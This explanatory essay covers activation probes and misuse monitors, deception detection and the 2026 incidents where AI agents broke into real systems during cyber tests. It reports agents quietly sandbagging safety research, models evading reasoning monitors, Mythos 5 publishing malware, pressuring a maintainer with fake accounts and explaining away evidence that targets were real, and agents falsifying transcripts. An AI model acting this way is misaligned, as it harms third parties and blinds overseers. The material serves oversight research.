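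Meanwhile, models' written reasoning had become less trustworthy. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, describes how Anthropic's training repeatedly exposed models' reasoning to the graders that scored their work. A model rewarded in this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good. In the affected training, the exposure rate reached 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 per cent for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding misconduct from monitors that could read its reasoning. The exposure may not be the cause, because Mythos Preview was more capable in general. Either way, it is harder to reuse the February argument that a model must do its planning where monitors can see it.

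One episode closely resembles the pathway in which a model deliberately does safety research badly. Anthropic had several Claude agents looking for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. One agent grew uneasy about the task, although it recognised the research as legitimate. It decided to only refine old techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and three days passed before someone who wondered about the slow progress read the notebook.

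The agents breached no safeguards, and the episode supports part of the February argument, since they wrote their decision down and a person found it. But it also shows a context-dependent behaviour spreading from agent to agent while the people in charge watched a score. An interpretability search for a hidden malicious goal would probably have found nothing, because the agents seem to have acted on scruples. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* points out that the company's case against this pathway assumes that researchers examine the work itself sceptically, which they do less as they automate more of it.

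thezvi has two further objections that apply to the February argument as well. A context-dependent fault might be triggered by the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, and no ordinary audit samples that context. And the eight pathways, which Anthropic kept, are dangers it has already thought about and prepared for, so good answers to all eight say little about a danger it did not foresee. The cybersecurity incidents illustrate this, since they led Anthropic to raise its rating although the eight pathways do not deal directly with that kind of event. thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as it assumes. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 runs, and Anthropic found out only when it later reviewed its records.

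By the time AI can automate research on a large scale, Anthropic plans to run systematic alignment assessments that make meaningful use of mechanistic interpretability, and to have red teams test its auditing methods. If those red teams plant faults that behavioural tests miss, Anthropic could replace "likely, though not certain" with a measured detection rate, at least for the kinds of fault they plant.

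## Monitors that read a model's activations during use

A developer can turn an interpretability finding into a safeguard by building a monitor from it. The monitor computes a score from the model's activations while somebody uses the model. If the score passes a set level, the system blocks the answer, pauses the agent or sends the conversation to a reviewer. A safety case that relies on such a monitor has to state how much dangerous behavior the monitor catches and what happens after it triggers, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works.

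*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that a signal about a model's reasoning, including one taken from activations, need not be a fully faithful record, only good enough to identify the property that worries the developer. This is a weaker requirement than the one Grosse's 2024 proposal set for its monitor. However, measured performance applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a probe catches 90 per cent of the faulty collision-stop code for one kind of robot, RobotCorp has to measure again before using the probe on code for another.

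### Training a probe and setting its threshold

The simplest monitor of this kind is a linear probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled short prompts as attacks or as harmless. The team ran the training prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from one layer near the middle.

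Training finds a list of weights, w, and a fixed offset, b. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the probe computes

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + b))

The output lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not Gemini itself, to push the output towards 1 for attacks and towards 0 for harmless prompts, with the largest penalties for confident mistakes.

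This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. If w is (2, −1) and the average activation is (1.5, 0.5), the score is 2.5. With b = −1, the output is about 0.82. A monitor would flag this prompt with a threshold of 0.8 but not with a threshold of 0.9.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate set of prompts by minimising a weighted average of the error rates. A false alarm on an ordinary request had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. False alarms on ordinary requests had the largest weight because nearly all requests to Gemini are ordinary, so even a slight rise in these errors would affect many users. The team could accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question.

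A developer worried about a rarer and worse hazard might weight the errors differently. Whatever the weights, a safety case should report the error rates separately, because a low average can hide a high error rate on the hazard that matters. The probe the team selected had a weighted error of 2.64 per cent, but it missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

Probes need little extra compute because the model already produces the activations they read. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute a language model needs to read the same prompts, with comparable accuracy. This makes it practical for a developer to run a probe on every request.

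### Failure on new kinds of input

The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, but people also give Gemini whole codebases. The long prompts in one of its tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe averages its scores across all tokens, so a 90-token request in a prompt of that length makes up one ten-thousandth of the average and barely changes the result. The probe missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent of those in long prompts.

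Using the highest score in the prompt instead of the average causes the opposite problem, false alarms on long prompts. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a falsely high score, a harmless prompt of a million tokens would contain at least one about 63 per cent of the time. The selected probe takes a weighted average of the scores in each sliding window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average.

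| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Sum of 20 separate highest scores | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest point of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute. Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the best run typically helped far less than switching from the linear probe to the best design.

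No design was best at everything. The running average, which Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025, caught about 95 per cent of the attacks that developed over several turns, but it also flagged 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security. In a test of deliberate evasion, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of the attacks.

A developer who had tested the linear probe only on short prompts could have accurately reported that it caught 86 per cent of attacks. A reader of the safety case could not have told from that figure that long prompts were a problem. The developer therefore has to compare the test prompts with what users actually send, and repeat the comparison as their habits change. It must also retrain and retest the probe for each new version of the model, because the same direction in the activations may no longer represent the same thing.

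Google has since deployed probes based on this work in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has built a similar system. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic's probes read all the model's layers and cover both the request and the reply. They are meant to detect assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and performed well in red-teaming. The digest describes cyberattacks as harder to detect, since requests for help with an attack closely resemble ordinary security work. Both systems are designed to detect people misusing a model, but not a model pursuing its own aims.

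### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose people have ten million conversations with a model each day, and ten of these are dangerous. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations and flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the monitor's alarms is real. The monitor is accurate, but harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every dangerous conversation instead of nine in ten would barely help. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

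Existing probes raise false alarms far more often than that. The lowest rate Kramár and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts was 0.1 per cent, for a probe design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program for improving algorithms. The selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of them, which would be 70,000 false alarms a day.

Whether this is tolerable depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If it declines to answer, one harmless user in a thousand has to rephrase a question. If it closes accounts, it punishes about 10,000 innocent people a day to stop nine harmful users. Having people read every flagged conversation, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time reviewers.

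### A second stage of review

Developers therefore put a slower, more careful classifier between the probe and the people. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's output is below the lower threshold, flags it if the output is above the upper one, and uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify it if the output is in between. When Flash classified about 8 per cent of cases, the two together made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

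In the example above, the company could have Flash check all 10,009 alarms. Many will be legitimate questions about security, and Flash flagged 14 per cent of those in Google's tests. At that rate, about 1,400 false alarms would reach human reviewers, along with eight of the nine real ones. About 30 people could read them in a day. Flash flagged only 0.3 per cent of ordinary prompts, and using that rate would give an estimate of about 30 false alarms. The company should therefore measure Flash's error rate on conversations the cyberattack probe has flagged.

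Anthropic also ranks conversations for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works through text and does not read activations directly. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It returns the type of harm, a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

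On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier classed as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At ten million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily, so reviewers would depend heavily on the ranking. The 78 per cent figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for any kind of misuse that both miss. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is good evidence that it adds something to them.

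### Acting before the harm

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody, or some piece of software, acts on it soon enough:

time to raise the alarm + time to review it + time to stop the model < time until the harm

Google's misuse probes check the request, so the system can respond before Gemini has written anything. But an agent may work for hours, and signs of trouble may appear only partway through. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That limits the delay after the order, but an alarm raised on Friday evening might still go unread until Monday.

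A monitor can give warning well before harm occurs. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement about the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI believes its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, knowing what the agents had done, so it is weaker evidence than a blind test.

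Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separates monitoring that examines records afterwards from measures that block an action. Anthropic also makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, which is sensible because a late alarm is still useful if someone can undo the damage. If a monitor flags faulty collision-stop code three days after RobotCorp's agent wrote it, the company can remove it before it reaches a robot. But if the agent could send commands directly to a moving arm, an alarm even three seconds after a bad command might come too late.

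The monitor also has to be running wherever the danger is. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards when they broke into real systems during tests. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring. These include claims that monitors cover every internal use of the model, that they would detect a model running without authorisation, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. The last claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which might share a fault with the model they watch.

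Multiplying these conditions gives the share of danger that the whole arrangement stops. Suppose monitors cover 95 per cent of dangerous sessions and catch 90 per cent of those. The second stage keeps 90 per cent of the real alarms, and staff act in time on 80 per cent of the rest:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62

In a hypothetical monitoring system, a probe catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions it reads, but the system as a whole stops only 62 per cent of dangerous sessions. Any safety case that relies on a monitor needs real figures, each measured on the cases that got through the previous step.

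### Translating activations into text

A probe answers only the question its trainers chose. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce a written description of an activation without anyone choosing a question first. They use two extra copies of the model. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

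activation → description → rebuilt activation

Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. It doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so a description could help the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

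Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 per cent of the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognised the test, though it never said so. The descriptions also suggested evaluation awareness on 26 per cent of a popular set of programming problems. In real conversations the figure was below 1 per cent. This contrast is reassuring about the tool, because descriptions that mentioned tests at random would do so just as often in real conversations.

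The tool also helped in the auditing game with the hidden objective. Without access to the training data, an auditor found the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. This clear improvement answers the complaint that earlier tools mostly helped auditors search incriminating training data, but the success rate is still far too low for an alarm that a company depends on.

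The descriptions can also be wrong. One mentioned the words "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text Claude was reading. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the text, but a false claim about what Claude was thinking can't be checked that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that the results depend on which layer the researchers read. It says the tool is good enough for generating hypotheses, provided someone checks them independently.

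The tool's use is also limited by how much compute it needs. It generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 2,000-token conversation at 300 tokens each would take 600,000 tokens for a single layer. In May, Anthropic called this impractical for long transcripts and for large-scale monitoring during training. A developer could use less compute by running a lightweight probe on everything and generating descriptions only around the moments it flags.

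The J++ lens, a simpler tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, may also help. It needs only one linear map for each layer, whereas a natural language autoencoder needs a whole language model to write the description. Anthropic published preliminary results on the lens in October 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

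By December 2026, Anthropic was running monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so a safety case for a Claude model would have to reach an acceptable level of risk through other safeguards. It could credit these monitors only with catching dangers that the other safeguards miss.

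### Labelling deception

Kramár and colleagues could test their probes because experts can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with an attack. Labelling a reply as deceptive is harder because it requires knowing what the model believed and was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

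One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives a predator by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

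Researchers can test whether a behaviour is an attempt to deceive or a learned habit by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it needs to go out, it has probably learned a habit. Similar experiments on a language model take a lot of work for each example, and a detector requires many examples.

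Assistants are usually honest, so researchers who need deceptive replies often put the model in a story that encourages lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such scenarios in their 2025 work on deception probes. A model in such a story may be deceiving someone or only playing its assigned part, so a probe that separates its replies from honest ones may be detecting role-play rather than deception. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe, so a reply that looks like a lie may be an honest mistake.

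Even a success can be hard to interpret. In the British sandbagging game, the auditors' deception probes gave Cedar high scores, but Cedar had only learned to imitate a weaker model and may not have intended to mislead anyone. It is unclear whether this counts as detecting strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round the problem:

- Detect statements that the model believes to be false, and leave its intentions aside. Researchers must still establish what it believes.
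- Take the labels from the model's written reasoning. They thought this sound for the models of 2025, but it becomes less useful as models reason more without writing.
- Train model organisms to deceive. Their motives are as uncertain as those of other models.
- Collect cases of deception that arise by themselves in ordinary use.
- Train on simple cases and hope that the detector also works on complex ones.

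They think each of these could help but none is sufficient alone. The last is the most tempting because machine learning has often succeeded this way. It may work for deception too, but researchers still need some confirmed cases of complex deception to check.

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by monitoring what an agent does, regardless of its intentions. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because an investigator can often check whether an agent altered its tests or copied the answers. Developers could claim in a safety case that a monitor catches a given share of such cheating without having to explain why the agent cheated.

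OpenAI's internal system also combines activation probes with checks on behaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes probes as the bottom layer, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. According to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*, the activation classifiers run on every token the models generate. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where it knows what the agents did. It also audits current internal traffic and has red teams attack the monitors.

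RobotCorp could do something similar by training a probe on code with known faults. The company would want alarms for both accidental and deliberate faults, since either kind in a collision stop can injure a worker. This approach is weakest when the act looks innocent, as when an agent does slightly worse research than it could. The main difference between a fault and an ordinary limitation is then intent, and the labels for intent are again missing.

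### Monitorability

A monitor's performance depends partly on the model it watches. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well the available evidence about an AI system, including its actions and outputs, lets people work out what it is doing and whether it works as it should. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, and it expects that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

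The warning draws on a report from May, for which the institute interviewed outside experts. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a post introducing the report, describes it as an account of how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Taylor, speaking personally, calls present oversight "Not great, not terrible". Taylor thinks people can usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaves, for instance when they read its written reasoning, and can usually find a hidden goal that the model is aware of. Taylor worries that this may be the easy period, because more capable models will be better at subverting oversight and will do work that people find harder to follow.

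Researchers have begun to measure monitorability. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using a monitor's measured performance to decide how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to a model's written reasoning outperform those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Developers can sometimes make monitoring easier without losing ability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, but the smaller model uses more computing power overall.

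Developers could easily lose the evidence that a model's written reasoning provides. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several companies and institutions, called this evidence useful but imperfect and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it. Activation monitors are an obvious fallback if written reasoning becomes less informative, and Lindsey gives this as a reason to improve, test and deploy them urgently. But a high detection rate for a monitor that reads text doesn't show that one that reads activations will perform as well. The developer has to measure the replacement separately, preferably while the written reasoning is still good enough to help label the test cases.

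New designs could also change how much a model can compute without producing anything people can read. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes tracking "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can compute this way. It wants companies to report this depth for all their general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, and outside evaluators to verify the reports. The reports would include research prototypes that a company never plans to release, because design changes would appear there first.

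## Investigating the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In a safety case, people use evidence about a system to predict what it will do, whereas accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards. Investigators had several occasions to do this in 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's investigators examined activations as well as transcripts, so their investigations give some idea of how much of a real harm an internal finding can explain.

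### What happened

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and found a fourth incident in August. In each incident, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

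| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | The internet was a complete replica, until it recognised a real company |
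| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, in the worst of them copying user data and deleting an account | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information | The machines belonged to the exercise |

The UK AI Security Institute discovered a similar incident in late July, in tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this serious,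 although it caused no real-world harm. The institute's system had reached a hazardous state without causing a loss, unlike in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the attacked company lost data.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had regularly written that the internet was a simulation, and the company took this to be what Claude believed. Researchers at the British institute were more careful, and said in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

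In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies what it is doing, and recklessness, in which the model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Most of the evidence for the new explanation is behavioural. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted the evidence as real after only 1 per cent of its actions, treated it as simulated after 72 per cent, and did not address the question after the rest.

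This comparison probably overstates the bias, because Mythos 5 had legitimate reasons to expect a simulation and the fresh copies didn't. Its exercise had begun in a simulation, and its instructions ruled out internet access.

The results of a second experiment are harder to dismiss. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package, the rate was close to zero, even though it had seen much more evidence that the internet was real. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgement in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent.

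The institute reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers also have such files. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, namely that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

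### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of activations, and a "template lens" measured how closely an activation resembled the average activation before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not mention that possibility. The lens found words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control sentences. Anthropic concludes that this "weakly suggests" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

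I think "weakly" is right, partly because "real" can mean several things. When Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, the autoencoder's description was that a real payment page had loaded. That could reflect an unspoken belief that the page was not simulated, or it could mean only that the page worked. The 19 per cent figure would also be more informative alongside the rate for exercises that really were simulated. If the tool produced the same signal in 15 per cent of those, only four percentage points would be left to explain.

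Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 was rationalising when it answered questions. In 4 per cent of the answers that denied any harm, the descriptions repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and the descriptions may simply summarise that argument.

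The internal research model's activations, by contrast, showed no hidden doubts during the incident, except at one point where it seemed to keep building reasons to continue after establishing that its internet access was real. This partly supports the reliability of its written reasoning, in which it honestly reported a mistaken conclusion for most of the run.

In later questioning, the research model wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but carried on with the task in 210 of them. Ten of the 210 showed a stable signal of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but if it covered only the 15 remaining answers to this question, a signal that occurs in 5 per cent of answers would have a nearly even chance of appearing in none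 of them.

The internal evidence supported Anthropic's change of mind but did not cause it. Without the activations, the company would still have had the contradictory answers and the fall in acknowledged harm. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both interpretability tools only read activations, so they could not show whether a representation of "real" affected what Mythos 5 did. Researchers could test this by steering the model away from that representation at the moment of decision and seeing whether it attacked more often.

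Even then, investigators would have to decide what counts as a model's belief. A model might represent a website as real but the whole situation as an exercise, and act only on the second. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions and about what the evidence meant.

### Changing what the model knew

A counterfactual test checks whether the harm would still have happened without a suspected cause. When the suspected cause was something the model believed, Anthropic could run this test almost literally. It returned to a point in a transcript, changed what the model had read or written, and let the model continue from there many times.

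| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Continued about 45% of the time, as before |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | Never published the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Research model | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | Stood down in 100% of runs, up from 5.5% |
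| Research model | Inserted "this is simulated" into its reasoning | Never stood down |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | Acted against the company 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against it 23% of the time, mostly by only reading |

The three models' behaviour needs different explanations. The research model's actions depended heavily on what it concluded about its surroundings. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission. With the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it attacked just as often. Anthropic's July explanation, that the models mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, therefore fits the research model fairly well and Mythos 5 badly.

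Järviniemi and colleagues found an even wider gap between what Mythos 5 said and did. They took a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

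Timing may explain why one line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route in Anthropic's experiment while 16 pieces of information failed in the institute's. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, before the model had committed to its plan. The institute put its information in a summary of past work, just before the model submitted the malicious code. Anthropic found a similar effect with a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three turns since reading it.

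### The model's disposition

To test whether the fault lay in a particular model, Anthropic gave several models the transcript up to the moment of decision. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 every time. This suggests that the model's disposition mattered a great deal. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 hardly ever held back and did worse than Mythos 5, so a model that is cautious in one situation may not be in another. The test also covered only a single turn, after another model had done the earlier work.

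Anthropic also looked for causes in training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model only for accepting that a task is impossible. Employees found that version more usable. Afterwards, the company took a copy from midway through training and trained it further with a broader set of these exercises. This copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

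Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it has not found a single root cause. The comparison used 12 simulated scenarios, so it does not show that the better-trained copy would not have published the package.

### The environment, the monitors and the response

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the open connection was far from sufficient to cause harm, since the first three incidents involved only six of the roughly 141,000 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet.

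Other faults in the environments pushed the models towards outside systems. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model could not finish its task. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered a legitimate way to end the exercise, the model took it every time within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work.

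The British institute's technical report listed five possible contributing factors, according to the legal news service Out-Law. They included the disabled safeguards, the deliberate internet access and the lack of any explicit statement of what the agents must not do online. Another possible factor was the running summary of Mythos 5's work, which misleadingly called real people "personas". When Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, the attacks continued, so the misleading wording was not necessary for the attacks.

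Monitoring failed less clearly, because how well it worked depended partly on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour in replays, but the monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not, because the reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

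A fast response would have helped in some incidents more than others. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between first reaching the internet and publishing the package, so a person who received an alarm at the start would probably have had hours to stop it. The software repository removed the package within an hour, but the 15 machines had already installed it. Opus 4.7 began copying users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company, so only an automatic block could reliably have acted in time.

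Discovery was sometimes much slower. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a different approach to test design. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations.

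### Why the internal explanation is only part of the cause

Even if the activations had proved that Mythos 5 correctly identified the internet as real and then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion, that would not have been the only correct explanation of the harm. A closed connection, a model that did not proceed, or an alarm that somebody acted on would each have prevented it. When several causes are all necessary, removing any one of them prevents the harm, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

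The counterfactual test can also give a wrong answer when one cause can replace another. Anthropic's unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Someone who checked only the original route would have concluded that the line eliminated the danger.

The internal explanation is probably the least useful one available for preventing a repeat of these incidents, since isolating a test network is easier than changing how a model reasons. It is more useful where isolation is impossible, as with RobotCorp's coding agent, which has to work on software for real robots. If the agent tends to explain away evidence of danger, the company needs to know that before it chooses the agent's permissions.

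### OpenAI's agents

The investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face relied on different evidence. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the message board the agents had used to communicate. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

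Henry searched the report's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He reports the same result for OpenAI's 51-page account. A word search could miss internal evidence described in other terms. However, METR also wrote that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either, so internal evidence probably played no part in METR's conclusions.

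Transcripts are good evidence of which agents did what and how they shared information, but weaker evidence of motive, especially here, because the agents believed a scorer would read them. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

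Activations recorded at the time would have given METR a second record, which the agents could not have changed just by rewriting their transcripts. Investigators could have checked whether an agent represented a scorer while it was explaining its actions, and whether it represented Hugging Face as a real company outside the exercise. These checks might have helped them distinguish curiosity about the scoring from an attempt to cheat. Judging by Anthropic's results, METR would probably have found a few more hints but still been unsure of the motive. OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning was also not running, and activations could not have explained why.

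### Hindsight and re-enactment

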